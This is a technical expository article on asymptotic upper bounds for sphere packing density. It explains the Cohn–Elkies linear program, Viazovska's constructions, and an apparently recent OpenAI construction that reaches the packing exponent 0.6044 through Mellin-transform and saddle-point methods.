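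| 96 | 1.30 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.11 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.79 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.10 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 120 | 3.94 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.45 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.05 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.06 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.63 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The ratio of the last column to the one before it falls from 0.377 in dimension 24 to 0.372 in dimension 120. Sardari and Zargar conjectured that it tends to 1/e, or about 0.368. Zargar (2024) proved this in *Stiefel manifolds and upper bounds for spherical codes and packings*, using sharper estimates of Levenshtein's polynomials near their largest roots. The factor 1/e replaces 0.4325 rather than multiplying it, because both are relative to the same earlier bound. Combined with Cohn and Zhao's average gain, it lowers the bound to about 0.29 of what Levenshtein's polynomials gave with the original geometry.

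The table also shows that a bound with a better exponent may be stronger only in high enough dimensions. The 1978 bound's exponent is larger by almost 0.1 than that of the bound Rogers proved in 1958, but the 1978 bound is weaker until somewhere between dimensions 108 and 120.

### Why the exponent stayed at 0.599

Zargar proved that 1/e is the best possible factor for this construction with Levenshtein's polynomials, whatever the starting angle between 60° and 90°, so enlarging the ball could not change the exponent. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. If R grows by a fraction 1/d, the added shell already makes up about 63 per cent of the enlarged ball. A much larger increase would put almost every pair of points in that shell, where contributions can be positive, and the total would no longer stay below zero.

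An increase of 1/d is 0.1 per cent in dimension 1,000 and 0.001 per cent in dimension 100,000. Getting from the old exponent to OpenAI's in this way would require R to grow by 0.37 per cent in every high dimension.

The other possibility was a better bound on codes. Lowering the code term at 63° by any fixed amount would have raised the packing exponent by the same amount. But Levenshtein's polynomials are already the best of their degree or lower, so an improvement required higher degrees. In 1996, Boyvalenkov, Danev and Bumova determined when better polynomials exist and constructed some. According to Sardari and Zargar, the degrees of these polynomials grow at the same rate as Levenshtein's, and the exponent did not change.

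Computers could find better functions in particular dimensions, but not a formula that worked in every dimension. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues calculated what should be very nearly the best bound from Delsarte's method at 60° in every dimension up to 424. Zargar notes that semidefinite programming, a stronger method that can consider more than two points at a time, is practical only in low dimensions.

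Mathematicians could also have avoided spherical codes by using the Cohn–Elkies linear program, but in high dimensions the best auxiliary functions they knew were built from spherical codes and gave the same exponent as the 1978 bound. OpenAI built its functions by modifying a Gaussian. It also improved the bounds on spherical codes, and recovered the exponent 0.6044 from them by letting the angle shrink to zero. Spherical codes could therefore also have led to the new exponent, but only with better auxiliary functions than Levenshtein's.

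## How does the Cohn–Elkies method turn a function into a bound?

The Cohn–Elkies method applies Delsarte's idea directly to the centres of a packing, without going through spherical codes. It again calculates one sum in two ways, using the Fourier transform instead of the Gegenbauer polynomials. Cohn and Elkies proved the underlying theorem in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*. They credit Gorbachev with finding essentially the same result independently, by a slightly different proof, and OpenAI names the bound after all three.

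### The conditions and the bound

As before, the balls have radius 1/2, so any two centres are at least 1 apart. An auxiliary function f on d-dimensional space must satisfy three conditions:

- f̂(ξ) ≥ 0 for every ξ
- f̂(0) > 0
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ 1

Both f and f̂ must also shrink fast enough far from the origin for the sums in the proof to converge. Every such function gives the bound

Δ_d ≤ (v_d/2^d) · f(0)/f̂(0).

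Here v_d/2^d is the volume of one ball, so f(0)/f̂(0) is an upper limit on the number of centres per unit of volume.

The value f̂(0) is the total of f over all of space, so a good auxiliary function has a large total compared with f(0). The conditions limit how large that total can be. Beyond distance 1 from the origin, f is never positive, so that region cannot increase the total. Within distance 1, f is never larger than f(0), because f is a sum of waves with nonnegative amounts f̂(ξ), and all the waves peak at the origin. The ball of radius 1 has volume v_d, so the total is at most v_d f(0), and no auxiliary function can give a bound below 2^(−d).

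Multiplying f by a positive constant doesn't change the ratio, so we can fix f̂(0) = 1 and make f(0) as small as possible. The conditions and the quantity to minimise are then linear in f, so this is a linear program. We can also replace f by its average over all rotations, since this preserves the conditions and the values of f and f̂ at the origin. The averaged function depends on only one variable, the distance |x|.

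If f is nonpositive only from some other distance r onwards, rescaling turns the bound into v_d(r/2)^d · f(0)/f̂(0).

### Poisson summation

The proof relies on a formula about lattices. Let Λ be a lattice, and let |Λ| be the volume of space per lattice point. The dual lattice Λ* consists of all the frequencies y for which y·x is a whole number at every point x of Λ. These are the waves that peak at every lattice point. The Poisson summation formula is

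Σ f(x) = (1/|Λ|) Σ f̂(y),

where x runs over Λ on the left and y runs over Λ* on the right.

To prove the formula, we add together copies of f, one centered at each lattice point. This sum repeats with the lattice, so it is a sum of waves whose frequencies are the points of Λ*. The wave with frequency y has coefficient f̂(y)/|Λ|. At the origin, the copies add up to the sum of f over Λ, and every wave equals 1, so the sum of f over Λ equals the sum of the coefficients.

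For example, if Λ is the set of even integers, then |Λ| = 2 and Λ* consists of the multiples of 1/2. With f(x) = e^(−πx²), which is its own Fourier transform, the terms on the left at 0, 2 and −2 add up to about 1.000007. The terms on the right shrink more slowly, but half their sum, (1 + 0.91188 + 0.08643 + 0.00170 + 0.00001)/2, is also about 1.00001.

### The proof for lattices

Suppose the centres of a packing form a lattice Λ. The packing has 1/|Λ| centres per unit of volume, so its density is v_d/(2^d |Λ|).

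1. Every nonzero point of Λ is at distance 1 or more from the origin, where f is at most zero. Dropping these points can only increase the left-hand sum, so Σ f(x) ≤ f(0).
2. Every term on the right-hand side is nonnegative. Dropping all of them except y = 0 can only decrease that side, so it is at least f̂(0)/|Λ|.
3. The two sides are equal, so f̂(0)/|Λ| ≤ f(0), and therefore 1/|Λ| ≤ f(0)/f̂(0).
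4. Multiplying by the volume of a ball, v_d/2^d, gives the bound.

### From lattices to all packings

In a periodic packing, the centres form N copies of a lattice Λ, shifted by t₁, …, t_N, so there are N/|Λ| centres per unit of volume. We add up f(x + t_j − t_k) over every lattice point x and all j and k. Each x + t_j − t_k is the difference between two centres, so unless the centres are the same, its length is at least 1 and f is at most 0 there. The centres are the same in N terms, each equal to f(0), so the sum is at most N f(0).

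Applying Poisson summation to each pair of shifts multiplies f̂(y) by the sum of cos(2πy·(t_j − t_k)) over all pairs. That factor equals

(Σ cos 2πy·t_j)² + (Σ sin 2πy·t_j)²,

which is never negative. At y = 0 it is N². The sum is therefore at least N² f̂(0)/|Λ|, and comparing the two estimates gives N/|Λ| ≤ f(0)/f̂(0).

Periodic packings come arbitrarily close to the greatest density. We can turn any packing into a periodic one by keeping only the balls that lie inside a very large box and repeating the box throughout space. This loses density only near the walls, and the loss becomes negligible as the box grows. The bound therefore holds for irregular packings too. Cohn points out that nobody knows whether a periodic packing reaches the maximum density in the unsolved dimensions.

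Cohn and Zhao gave another proof that doesn't use lattices. They take the N centres in a large region of volume V, give each a weight of 1, and spread a weight of −N evenly over the region. Because f̂ is nonnegative, the sum of f(x − y) over all pairs, each multiplied by its two weights, is at least zero. The pairs of centres contribute at most N f(0). Ignoring effects at the edge of the region, the pairs involving the spread-out weight contribute −2N² f̂(0)/V + N² f̂(0)/V. So N f(0) − N² f̂(0)/V ≥ 0, which is the same bound.

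### Dimension 1

In one dimension, the triangle function gives an exact answer. It is defined by f(x) = 1 − |x| for |x| ≤ 1 and f(x) = 0 elsewhere, so it satisfies the condition beyond distance 1.

The triangle measures how much the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 overlaps a copy of itself shifted by x. The function that equals 1 on that interval, the earlier example of a transform with negative values, has the transform sin(πξ)/(πξ). For functions built from overlaps in this way, the transform is the square of the original one, so

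f̂(ξ) = (sin(πξ)/(πξ))².

f̂ is a square, so it is never negative, as the method requires. The triangle's height is f(0) and its area is f̂(0), and both equal 1. A ball of radius 1 on the line is a segment of length v₁ = 2, so the bound is (2/2) · 1 = 1, a density that segments laid end to end reach.

The triangle is not the only function that works. Cohn and Elkies also give

f(x) = (1/(1 − x²)) · (sin(πx)/(πx))²,

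which proves the same bound.

### What a perfect function must look like

In higher dimensions, overlapping a ball with itself proves only that the density is at most 1. A Gaussian multiplied by a polynomial does better. In dimension 8, for instance, take

f(x) = (1 − π|x|²/5) e^(−π|x|²), with f̂(ξ) = (1/5 + π|ξ|²/5) e^(−π|ξ|²).

The transform f̂ is positive everywhere, f(0)/f̂(0) = 5, and f is nonpositive for r ≥ √(5/π) ≈ 1.26. This gives an upper bound of 0.509 on the density, about twice the E8 lattice packing's density of 0.254.

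Higher-degree polynomials come much closer. Cohn and Elkies searched by computer for the best places to make the function touch zero without crossing it. With eleven such places, their bounds were 1.000001 times the density of the E8 packing in dimension 8 and 1.0007071 times that of the Leech lattice packing in dimension 24. The best earlier bounds were 1.01216 and 1.27241 times those densities. Cohn and Elkies conjectured that in dimensions 2, 8 and 24, some function gives a bound exactly equal to the density of a packing.

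The lattice proof drops every term except the one at the origin on each side, so the bound is exact only if all the dropped terms are zero. This means f must be zero at every nonzero lattice point, and f̂ must be zero at every nonzero point of the dual lattice. The triangle meets this requirement, since both it and its transform are zero at every nonzero whole number.

The E8 and Leech lattices are their own duals when scaled to have one point per unit of volume. At this scale, the distances from the origin to other lattice points are √2, √4, √6 and so on in E8, and √4, √6, √8 and so on in the Leech lattice. Both f and f̂ must touch zero without changing sign at each of these distances, except that f crosses from positive to negative at the shortest one.

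Before anyone had proved that these functions exist, Cohn and Miller (2016) calculated approximations to them in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*. The approximations gave density bounds accurate to more than fifty decimal places in both dimensions. With f(0) = 1, the function for dimension 8 appeared to begin 1 − (27/10)|x|² near the origin, and its transform 1 − (3/2)|x|². The later coefficients showed no such simple pattern, so these values did not lead to a formula.

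### How Viazovska found them

Viazovska (2016), in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*, built the function from two parts, one equal to its own Fourier transform and one equal to minus its own transform. Each part has to touch zero at the E8 distances. Writing r for |x|, she used the factor sin²(πr²/2), which touches zero whenever r² is an even number. For r > √2, her function has the form

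g(r) = (π/2160) sin²(πr²/2) ∫ A(t) e^(−πr²t) dt,

where t runs from 0 to infinity. The integral is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, and A(t) sets the amount of each.

The sine factor puts the zeros in the right places but makes the Fourier transform harder to control. In dimension 8, the transform of e^(−πr²t) is t^(−4) e^(−πr²/t), so without the sine factor, a mixture would equal its own transform if A(t) = t²A(1/t). Multiplying by sin²(πr²/2) shifts t by the imaginary number i in both directions. Viazovska therefore needed functions that behave well both when t becomes 1/t and when t shifts by i. Modular forms, a class of functions from number theory, have both kinds of symmetry. According to Cohn, number theorists had hoped to use them since 2003 but could not see how to connect them to the problem. *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (2016) explains that the part equal to its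 own transform needs a quasimodular form, which is slightly less symmetric.

To check the signs, Viazovska used computer arithmetic with guaranteed error limits to prove that A(t) is negative for every t, so g is never positive beyond √2. The transform ĝ has the same form, but with a function B(t) that is positive for every t. As t grows, A(t) behaves like −(72/π²)e^(2πt), so the integral for g diverges as r approaches √2 from above. This cancels one of the two zeros that the sine factor has there, and g changes sign as required. B(t) has no such exponential term, so ĝ touches zero at √2 without changing sign.

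Since g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1 and r = √2, the bound is v₈(√2/2)⁸ = π⁴/384, which is the density of the E8 packing. Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Radchenko and Viazovska then used the same method to construct the function for dimension 24. Viazovska received a Fields Medal in July 2022 for solving the problem in dimension 8 and related work, according to *The work of Maryna Viazovska* (2022).

### Why high dimensions stayed opaque

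Viazovska knew where the zeros had to be because she had the right lattice. In most dimensions no packing matches the linear program, so there is no list of distances to start from. In dimension 16, Cohn reports that the best function becomes nonpositive at a computed value of r² = 3.02525931…, rather than at 3, the midpoint one might guess from 2 in dimension 8 and 4 in dimension 24. Nobody has identified this number. In the plane, the packing problem has been solved by other means, and Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues report that the linear program agrees with the solution to more than a thousand decimal places, but nobody has found a function that gives the exact bound.

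To study the limit of many dimensions, mathematicians needed a formula that worked in all of them. Cohn and Elkies had one, which generalises their second function for the line by replacing the sine with a Bessel function, the kind of wave that spreads out from a point. It gives the same bound that Levenshtein proved in 1979, with packing exponent log₂(4/e), or about 0.557. This is well below the 1978 exponent of 0.599, and in 2003 Cohn and Elkies did not know how to match the 1978 bound with their method.

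Gorbachev proved that the Bessel function is the best choice among auxiliary functions whose transforms vanish outside a ball of a certain size. A better auxiliary function must have a transform that extends beyond that ball, and Cohn and Elkies argued that this transform should also touch zero at some points. They looked for the optimum by changing the function slightly and checking whether the bound improved. This is harder when the transform touches zero, because many small changes would push it below zero at those points, and they could not solve the resulting problem.

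Cohn and Zhao closed the distance to 0.599 in 2012. They started with any function g that Delsarte's method can use for spherical codes with angle θ, where θ is at least 60°. From it they built the auxiliary function described in the previous section, with a large ball of radius R. Let c₀ be the average of g over random pairs of points on the sphere, which is the same c₀ as in Delsarte's bound g(1)/c₀. Then

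f(0) = v_d R^d · g(1) and f̂(0) = (v_d R^d)² · c₀.

When 2R = 1/sin(θ/2), the Cohn–Elkies bound from f is sin^d(θ/2) · g(1)/c₀, the same bound the geometric argument gives. The linear program can therefore give any bound obtained from spherical codes in this way.

This comparison shows that LP_d is at most the 1978 bound, but not that it is smaller by an exponential factor. Improving the exponent required auxiliary functions that did not come from the known functions for spherical codes.

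### The 2020 conjecture

The prediction of a better exponent came partly from physics. A conformal field theory is a quantum field theory that looks the same at every scale. In two dimensions, physicists describe such a theory with a partition function, a sum with one term for each of its states. The sum must stay the same when a parameter t, which acts as an inverse temperature, becomes 1/t. The modular bootstrap uses this symmetry to limit which theories can exist. One aim is to find the largest possible gap between a theory's two lowest energy levels.

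Hartman, Mazáč and Rastelli discovered the connection to packings in *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (2019). For one family of theories, each state contributes a Gaussian e^(−πt|x|²), up to a common factor, and the state's level is |x|²/2. Exchanging t and 1/t acts on these Gaussians as the Fourier transform does. Bounding the gap then means finding the sign-uncertainty radius R for functions equal to minus their Fourier transform.

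If an auxiliary function f satisfies f(0) = f̂(0), then f̂ − f is a function of this kind. Cohn and Elkies conjectured that the best radius is the same in both problems, and every calculation has agreed with this. The connection seems to lie in the two methods of proof. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues do not think it reflects a direct link between field theories and packings.

The team adapted a numerical method that three of its members had developed for the bootstrap. As in the earlier searches, the functions were Gaussians times polynomials. The best ones nearly always cross zero at R and touch it at N − 1 places further out, where N grows with the degree of the polynomial. The only exception the team found was in dimension 3, for some values of N. They turned this pattern into 2N equations with 2N unknowns and solved them by Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess. Solutions for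 small N supplied the guesses for larger N. Standard linear programming required too much computation at around N = 100, but the new method was fast enough to reach dimension 4,096.

The linear program's exponent approaches its limit slowly, so Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues studied the difference between it and the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent, whose limit they knew. The drops in this table were calculated from unrounded values.

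| Dimension | Difference in exponent | Drop since the previous row | Previous drop divided by this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.01075 | 0.00491 | 1.87 |
| 1,024 | 0.00816 | 0.00259 | 1.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.00682 | 0.00135 | 1.92 |
| 4,096 | 0.00611 | 0.00070 | about 1.9 |

If the difference approaches its limit at a rate proportional to 1/d, each doubling of the dimension should eventually halve the drop. The team assumed that each later drop would be smaller than the previous one by a factor between 1.92 and 2. The remaining drops then total between 0.00070 and 0.00077, leaving a final difference between 0.00534 and 0.00541. Adding this to 0.59906 gives their estimate of 0.6044. They extrapolated from a pattern in a few rows and acknowledged that the numbers could in principle behave differently in much higher dimensions, though they thought this implausible. OpenAI's proof gives a difference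 of 0.00534, at the lower end of their range.

The exact formula came from looking at the radius instead of the exponent. An exponent of 0.6044 ± 0.0001 means R/√d tends to a number between 0.318287 and 0.318333. This range contains 1/π = 0.318309…, and R = √d/π corresponds to the rate √(e/(2π)).

The team also compared R with the best radius for functions equal to their own transform. R is 25 per cent larger in dimension 4, but only 0.28 per cent larger in dimension 1,024 and 0.14 per cent larger in dimension 2,048. The shrinking gap supported a conjecture by Cohn and Gonçalves that the two radii grow at the same rate.

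## How was a function built that reaches the new exponent?

Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues had predicted that the best functions for the Cohn–Elkies linear program change sign at a distance of about √d/π from the origin, but they had no formula for such functions in high dimensions. OpenAI found one by starting with a Gaussian multiplied by a polynomial, which changes sign at about 0.399√d. The construction then alters the Gaussian to move the sign change inward, as close as we like to √d/π, or about 0.318√d. Most of the effort goes into making sure the function still meets all the other sign conditions.

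### From a radius to an exponent

The construction produces two functions, f₋ and f₊. Both depend only on the distance r from the origin, and both are smooth and shrink quickly as r grows. They have three properties:

- f₊ is the Fourier transform of f₋, and it is positive everywhere
- f₋(0) = f₊(0)
- f₋(r) is negative whenever r ≥ R

After rescaling, f₋ meets the Cohn–Elkies conditions and gives the bound v_d(R/2)^d · f₋(0)/f₊(0). Since f₋ and f₊ agree at the origin, this is

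LP_d ≤ v_d(R/2)^d.

The bound depends only on R. If R = c√d, Stirling's approximation for v_d shows that each added dimension multiplies the bound by about

c√(πe/2) ≈ 2.066c.

The packing exponent is −log₂ of this factor. The table converts some values, and for the 1929 and 1978 bounds it lists the radius that would give the same exponent.

| R/√d | Factor per dimension | Packing exponent | Where it comes from |
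|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4839 | 1 | 0 | density is at most 1 |
| 0.3989, or 1/√(2π) | 0.8244 | 0.2787 | Gaussian times a polynomial |
| 0.3422 | 0.7071 | 0.5 | Blichfeldt, 1929 |
| 0.3195 | 0.6602 | 0.5991 | Kabatiansky–Levenshtein, 1978 |
| 0.3183, or 1/π | 0.6577 | 0.6044 | OpenAI, 2026 |

The starting point is much worse than the 1929 bound. Reducing R by 1 per cent raises the exponent by about 0.0145, so the construction has to reduce R by about 20 per cent. Nearly all of that is needed just to match the 1978 bound.

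### The Mellin transform

The Mellin transform is a Fourier transform taken in the logarithm of the radius. For a function g of the distance r, and with λ = d/2, it is

X_g(t) = ∫ g(r) r^(λ−1−it) dr,

where r runs from 0 to infinity and t is any real number. The inverse formula rebuilds g:

g(r) = (r^(−λ)/2π) ∫ X_g(t) r^(it) dt.

The factor r^(it) equals cos(t log r) + i sin(t log r), a wave in log r with frequency t. Replacing g(r) by g(sr) shifts the graph sideways on a logarithmic scale, which only multiplies X_g(t) by s^(−λ+it).

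This makes the Mellin transform a good match for the Fourier transform in d dimensions. For a function of the distance alone, Vanoni and colleagues write the Fourier transform at frequency q as an integral of f(r) times a Bessel function of the product rq. On a logarithmic scale, a product becomes a sum. Stretching g by some factor squeezes ĝ by the same factor, so sliding the graph of g to the right slides the graph of ĝ to the left by an equal distance. A linear operation that behaves like this has to reverse the frequency t and multiply by some fixed function m:

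X_ĝ(t) = m(t) X_g(−t).

We can find m from a single example. The Gaussian e^(−πr²) has the Mellin transform

X_G(t) = ½ π^(−λ/2) · π^(it/2) Γ((λ − it)/2).

Since the Gaussian is its own Fourier transform, X_G(t) = m(t) X_G(−t). Dividing gives

m(t) = π^(it) · Γ((λ − it)/2) / Γ((λ + it)/2).

The construction depends on this functional equation, a known identity that Cohn and Miller had used in 2016 to study the special functions for dimensions 8 and 24. For real t, the two gamma values are complex conjugates, so m(t) has absolute value 1 and changes only the phase of each wave.

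Now multiply X_G(t) by an even function q, meaning that q(−t) = q(t). Applying the functional equation to the product gives

m(t) X_G(−t) q(−t) = X_G(t) q(t),

so the new function is also its own Fourier transform. Any even q works, as long as the result still decays quickly enough. To get a pair instead, multiply by two polynomials that are mirror images, with P₋(−ζ) = P₊(ζ). The functional equation then turns P₋ into P₊, so the function built with P₊ is the Fourier transform of the one built with P₋.

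Controlling a function and its transform together, which is normally hard, here only requires a symmetry that is easy to satisfy. OpenAI therefore looked for functions with the Mellin transforms

E(t)P₋(t/λ) and E(t)P₊(t/λ), where E(t) = π^(it/2) Γ((λ − it)/2) · e^(λh(t/λ))

and h is even. The polynomials determine the signs, and h determines the radius at which f₋ changes sign.

### How a polynomial sets the signs

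To find the sign of f₋(r), we have to evaluate the inverse formula, which is an integral over waves that mostly cancel. The saddle-point method avoids this cancellation by moving the integral into the complex plane. The integrand makes sense for complex t, and we can move the line of integration up or down without changing the integral, provided we don't cross a point where the integrand is infinite. Let

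t = λ(T + iu),

where T runs over the real numbers and u is the height of the line. The gamma function is infinite at 0, −1, −2 and so on, and the first of these corresponds to u = −1. Any height above −1 is therefore allowed.

For each radius r, we choose the height u at which the integrand is stationary at T = 0, so neither its size nor its phase changes to first order there. Contributions near T = 0 therefore add up instead of cancelling, and the integrand is tiny further away. For the plain Gaussian at height 1 in dimension 1,000, its size at T = 1 is about 10⁻²⁶ times its size at T = 0. The polynomial P₋ barely changes across such a narrow peak, and the other factors are positive there, so f₋(r) has the same sign as P₋(iu).

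Setting the derivative at T = 0 to zero gives the relation between height and radius. With h = 0 and d large, it is

r ≈ √((1 + u)d/(4π)).

The origin corresponds to u = −1, and larger radii correspond to greater heights.

OpenAI's polynomials are

P₊(ζ) = β + (1 + ζ²)(1 + iζ) and P₋(ζ) = β + (1 + ζ²)(1 − iζ),

where β is a small positive number. At ζ = iu they are real:

P₊(iu) = β + (1 − u)²(1 + u)
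P₋(iu) = β + (1 − u)(1 + u)².

P₊(iu) is positive for every u above −1. P₋(iu) is positive until u is just above 1 and negative after that. With β = 0.025, for example, it falls from 0.025 at u = 1 to −0.078 at u = 1.025. Both polynomials equal β at u = −1, so f₋(0) and f₊(0) are equal and positive.

No choice of polynomials can put the sign change below height 1 in this way. The mirror symmetry requires P₋(i) = P₊(−i). The equal values at the origin require P₊(−i) = P₋(−i), and their common value must be positive. So P₋ is positive at height 1, and f₋ is still positive at the corresponding radius. For the plain Gaussian, that radius is √(d/(2π)), or about 0.399√d.

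We can see the same radius in a simpler function. The even polynomial P₀(ζ) = −(1 + ζ²) gives a function f₀ that is its own Fourier transform. If h = 0, it works out, up to a positive constant, as

f₀(r) = r²(r² − (d + 2)/(2π)) e^(−πr²).

This function is zero at the origin and positive beyond radius √((d + 2)/(2π)). In dimension 100, that radius is 4.03, while √d/π is 3.18. A 2024 theorem of Cohn, Dong and Gonçalves, which OpenAI cites, shows that multiplying the Gaussian by a polynomial of higher degree does not help in the limit unless the degree grows at least in proportion to d. The remaining option is to change the Gaussian itself, so that height 1 corresponds to a smaller radius.

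### Moving the sign change inward

OpenAI wrote the even function h as a mixture of cosines:

h(ζ) = ∫ w(a)(cos(aζ) − 1) da,

where a runs over the positive numbers. The function w is a signed density, since it records how much of each cosine to use and can be positive or negative. Every w gives an even h, so none of them disturbs the Fourier symmetry.

Each a corresponds to a change of scale by a factor of e^(a/λ). Multiplying a function's Mellin transform by cos(at/λ) − 1 amounts to averaging two suitably weighted copies of the function, one squeezed and one stretched by that factor, and subtracting the original. In dimension 1,000 with a = 1, each copy differs in scale from the original by only 0.2 per cent. But h is multiplied by λ in the exponent, so the combined effect of these small changes doesn't fade as d grows.

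With w included, the relation between radius and height becomes

log r ≈ ½ log((1 + u)d/(4π)) + ∫ w(a) a sinh(ua) da.

The factor a sinh(ua) is positive when u is positive, so a negative w lowers the radius that corresponds to height 1, and a more negative w lowers it further.

The limit comes from the size of the integrand away from T = 0. Relative to the peak, that size is about e^(−λD(T)), and at height 1 in high dimensions

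D(T) = ∫ (1 − cos(aT)) · (e^(−2a)/(2a²) + w(a) cosh a) da.

The term e^(−2a)/(2a²) comes from the gamma function and makes the integrand decay, while a negative w counteracts this decay. If D(T) were negative for some T, the integrand would be exponentially larger there than at T = 0, and the sign of the integral would no longer follow from the polynomial's value at the peak.

Since 1 − cos(aT) is never negative, D(T) cannot be negative if the expression in the second bracket is at least zero for every a. The most negative w that satisfies this makes the bracket exactly zero:

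w*(a) = −e^(−2a)/(2a² cosh a).

It changes the log-radius at height 1 by

∫ w*(a) a sinh a da = −½ ∫ e^(−2a) (tanh a)/a da = −½ log(π/2).

A set of explanatory notes, OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, outlines how to evaluate this integral. Expanding e^(−2a) tanh a gives pairs of exponentials with alternating signs:

(e^(−2a) − e^(−4a)) − (e^(−4a) − e^(−6a)) + (e^(−6a) − e^(−8a)) − …

After division by a, each pair integrates to the logarithm of the ratio of its two rates. The total is

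log(2/1) − log(3/2) + log(4/3) − log(5/4) + …,

which is the logarithm of (2/1)(2/3)(4/3)(4/5)(6/5)(6/7)…, Wallis's product for π/2.

A shift of −½ log(π/2), or −0.2258, multiplies the radius by √(2/π), or 0.798. The new radius is therefore

(1/√(2π)) · √(2/π) · √d = √d/π.

This is the predicted radius. The condition on w looks stricter than necessary, because D(T) could stay positive even if the bracket were negative for some values of a. But relaxing the condition could not improve the exponent, since OpenAI also proved that no auxiliary function does better than 1/π in the limit.

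### Restoring the decay

The density w* cannot be used without modification. With w = w*, D(T) is zero for every T, so the integrand has no exponential peak at height 1. On the original line, where t is real, the gamma factor shrinks like e^(−π|t|/4), while the factor from w* grows like e^(π|t|/4). These exponentials cancel, so the result is not a smooth function that shrinks quickly at infinity.

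OpenAI therefore used slightly less than w*. It fixed a small positive number ε, kept w* only for a between ε² and log(1/ε), and multiplied it there by 1 − 2ε(1 + a). At ε = 0.01, the interval runs from 0.0001 to about 4.6, and the reduction grows from 2 per cent at the lower end to 11 per cent at the upper end. These changes leave a margin of decay proportional to ε and change the log-radius by an amount also proportional to ε.

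A second problem appears at heights well above 1. f₋ has to be negative at every radius beyond R, including very large ones, so we need a height for each radius. Let V(u) be the rate at which log r increases with u. V(u) also measures how sharp the peak is, because near T = 0 the size of the integrand is about e^(−λV(u)T²/2) times its maximum. V(1) is 1/4 for the plain Gaussian in high dimensions, but zero for w*.

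With w*, the radius would therefore start decreasing at height u = 1. At u = 2, the plain Gaussian's radius is 0.489√d, but w* would divide it by √3, giving 0.282√d, the same as at u = 0. The radius would not exceed √d/π at any height from 2 up. Trimming w* slightly moves the turning point but doesn't remove it, because sinh(ua) and cosh(ua) keep growing with u and amplify the negative part.

To correct this, OpenAI added a very small positive part to w, at much larger values of a:

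w(a) = Q/cosh a for a between B and B + 1, with B = 1/ε³ and Q = e^(−3εB/8).

At height u, the strength of this part is roughly Q e^((u−1)B), so it rises very steeply with u. The construction places the end of the sign change at u₀ = 1 + ε/4 and needs extra decay from U = 1 + ε/2 upwards. If ε = 0.1, for example, B is 1,000, and the strength is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at u₀ = 1.025 and about 270,000 at U = 1.05. The positive part therefore hardly affects the radius where f₋ changes sign, but it far outweighs the negative part a little further up. Between the two heights, the gamma function alone still provides enough decay.

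The positive part covers an interval of values of a because a single value's contribution to the decay would be proportional to 1 − cos(aT). That is zero whenever aT is a multiple of 2π, and the negative part could outweigh it there. Averaged over an interval of length 1, the contribution is positive for every T except zero. According to OpenAI's notes, this average is at least T²/25 or 1/25, whichever is smaller.

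The exact cutoffs are a matter of convenience. The paper keeps w* between ε² and log(1/ε), the notes keep it between ε³ and 10 log(1/ε), and both choices lead to the same limit.

### Checking the sign at every radius

With both parts of w in place, V(u) is positive at all the heights the proof uses, and the radius increases with u without limit. Each radius from a small value r* upwards therefore has exactly one height. OpenAI proved that at the radius with height u,

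f₋(r) = (a positive factor) · P₋(iu) · √(2π/(λV(u))) · (1 + an error),

and likewise for f₊ with P₊. The square root is the area under the bell-shaped peak.

The error has to tend to zero uniformly, so one dimension must be large enough for all the relevant radii at once. Showing that the error tends to zero at each radius separately would not be enough, because there are infinitely many radii and the dimensions they need might have no upper bound. OpenAI handled this by splitting the heights at U.

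Below U, the negative part of w cancels at most a fraction 1 − cε of the gamma function's decay, where c is a positive constant. The positive part can only add to the decay, so some decay remains at every T. Above U, the estimate splits T into three ranges. When T is close to zero, the integrand falls off like a bell curve. In the middle range, the distant positive part of w keeps the integrand exponentially small. Once |T| exceeds 1 + u, the gamma function adds decay that grows in proportion to |T|, which bounds the integrand on the rest of the line.

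Together these estimates show that f₋ is negative from R onwards, where R is the radius with height u₀, and that f₊ is positive from r* onwards. Inside R, f₋ can have any sign.

### Near the origin

The only remaining gap is the positivity of f₊ between 0 and r*. As r shrinks to zero, the height falls towards −1, where the gamma function is infinite, and the saddle-point estimate stops working. OpenAI used it down to the height

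u = −1 + (log λ)/(4λ)

and needed a different argument below that.

This argument moves the line of integration down past the points where the gamma function is infinite. They lie at t = −i(λ + 2n) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Crossing each one adds a term proportional to r^(2n), so the result is a power series in r² plus a remaining integral. After crossing about log λ of these points, OpenAI obtained

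f₊(r)/f₊(0) = A₀ − A₁y + A₂y²/2! − A₃y³/3! + … + a remainder,

where y is a constant times r² and the coefficients A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on are all close to 1. If they were exactly 1, this would be the beginning of the series for e^(−y), which is always positive. The constant is π multiplied by e raised to twice the shift in log-radius at height 1. For small ε the shift is close to −½ log(π/2), so the constant is close to π · (2/π) = 2. Near the origin, f₊ therefore looks like the Gaussian e^(−2r²), which is somewhat wider than the original e^(−πr²).

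To prove that f₊ is positive, the errors in approximating it by e^(−y) must be small compared with e^(−y), which is itself small when y is large. On the interval in question, y is at most (log λ)/8 plus a bounded amount, so e^(−y) is at least a positive constant times λ^(−1/8). Relative to e^(−y), the errors are at most of order (log λ)²/λ^(3/4), which tends to zero, so f₊ is positive on this interval too once d is large enough.

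The interval is short. In dimension one million, log λ is about 13, and the interval ends roughly 1 unit from the origin, while √d/π is about 318. The series has about 15 terms in that dimension.

### Taking the limits

The proof first holds ε constant while d grows, and R/√d approaches a number that depends on ε. It then lets ε shrink to zero, and that number approaches 1/π, which proves the upper bound in Theorem 1.1.

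The order of the limits helps explain why the theorem gives no bound for a particular dimension. With the paper's cutoffs, the log-radius is about 0.64ε above its ideal value. The radius that corresponds to the 1978 exponent is 0.37 per cent larger than √d/π, so the construction improves on that exponent only when ε is below about 0.0057. At ε = 0.005, the distant positive part of w lies between a = 8,000,000 and a = 8,000,001, and V(u₀) is about 0.0035, compared with 0.25 for the plain Gaussian at height 1. The dimension must then reach about 71,000 before the peak is as narrow as the plain Gaussian's is in dimension 1,000, and the proof's other estimates may need far larger dimensions.

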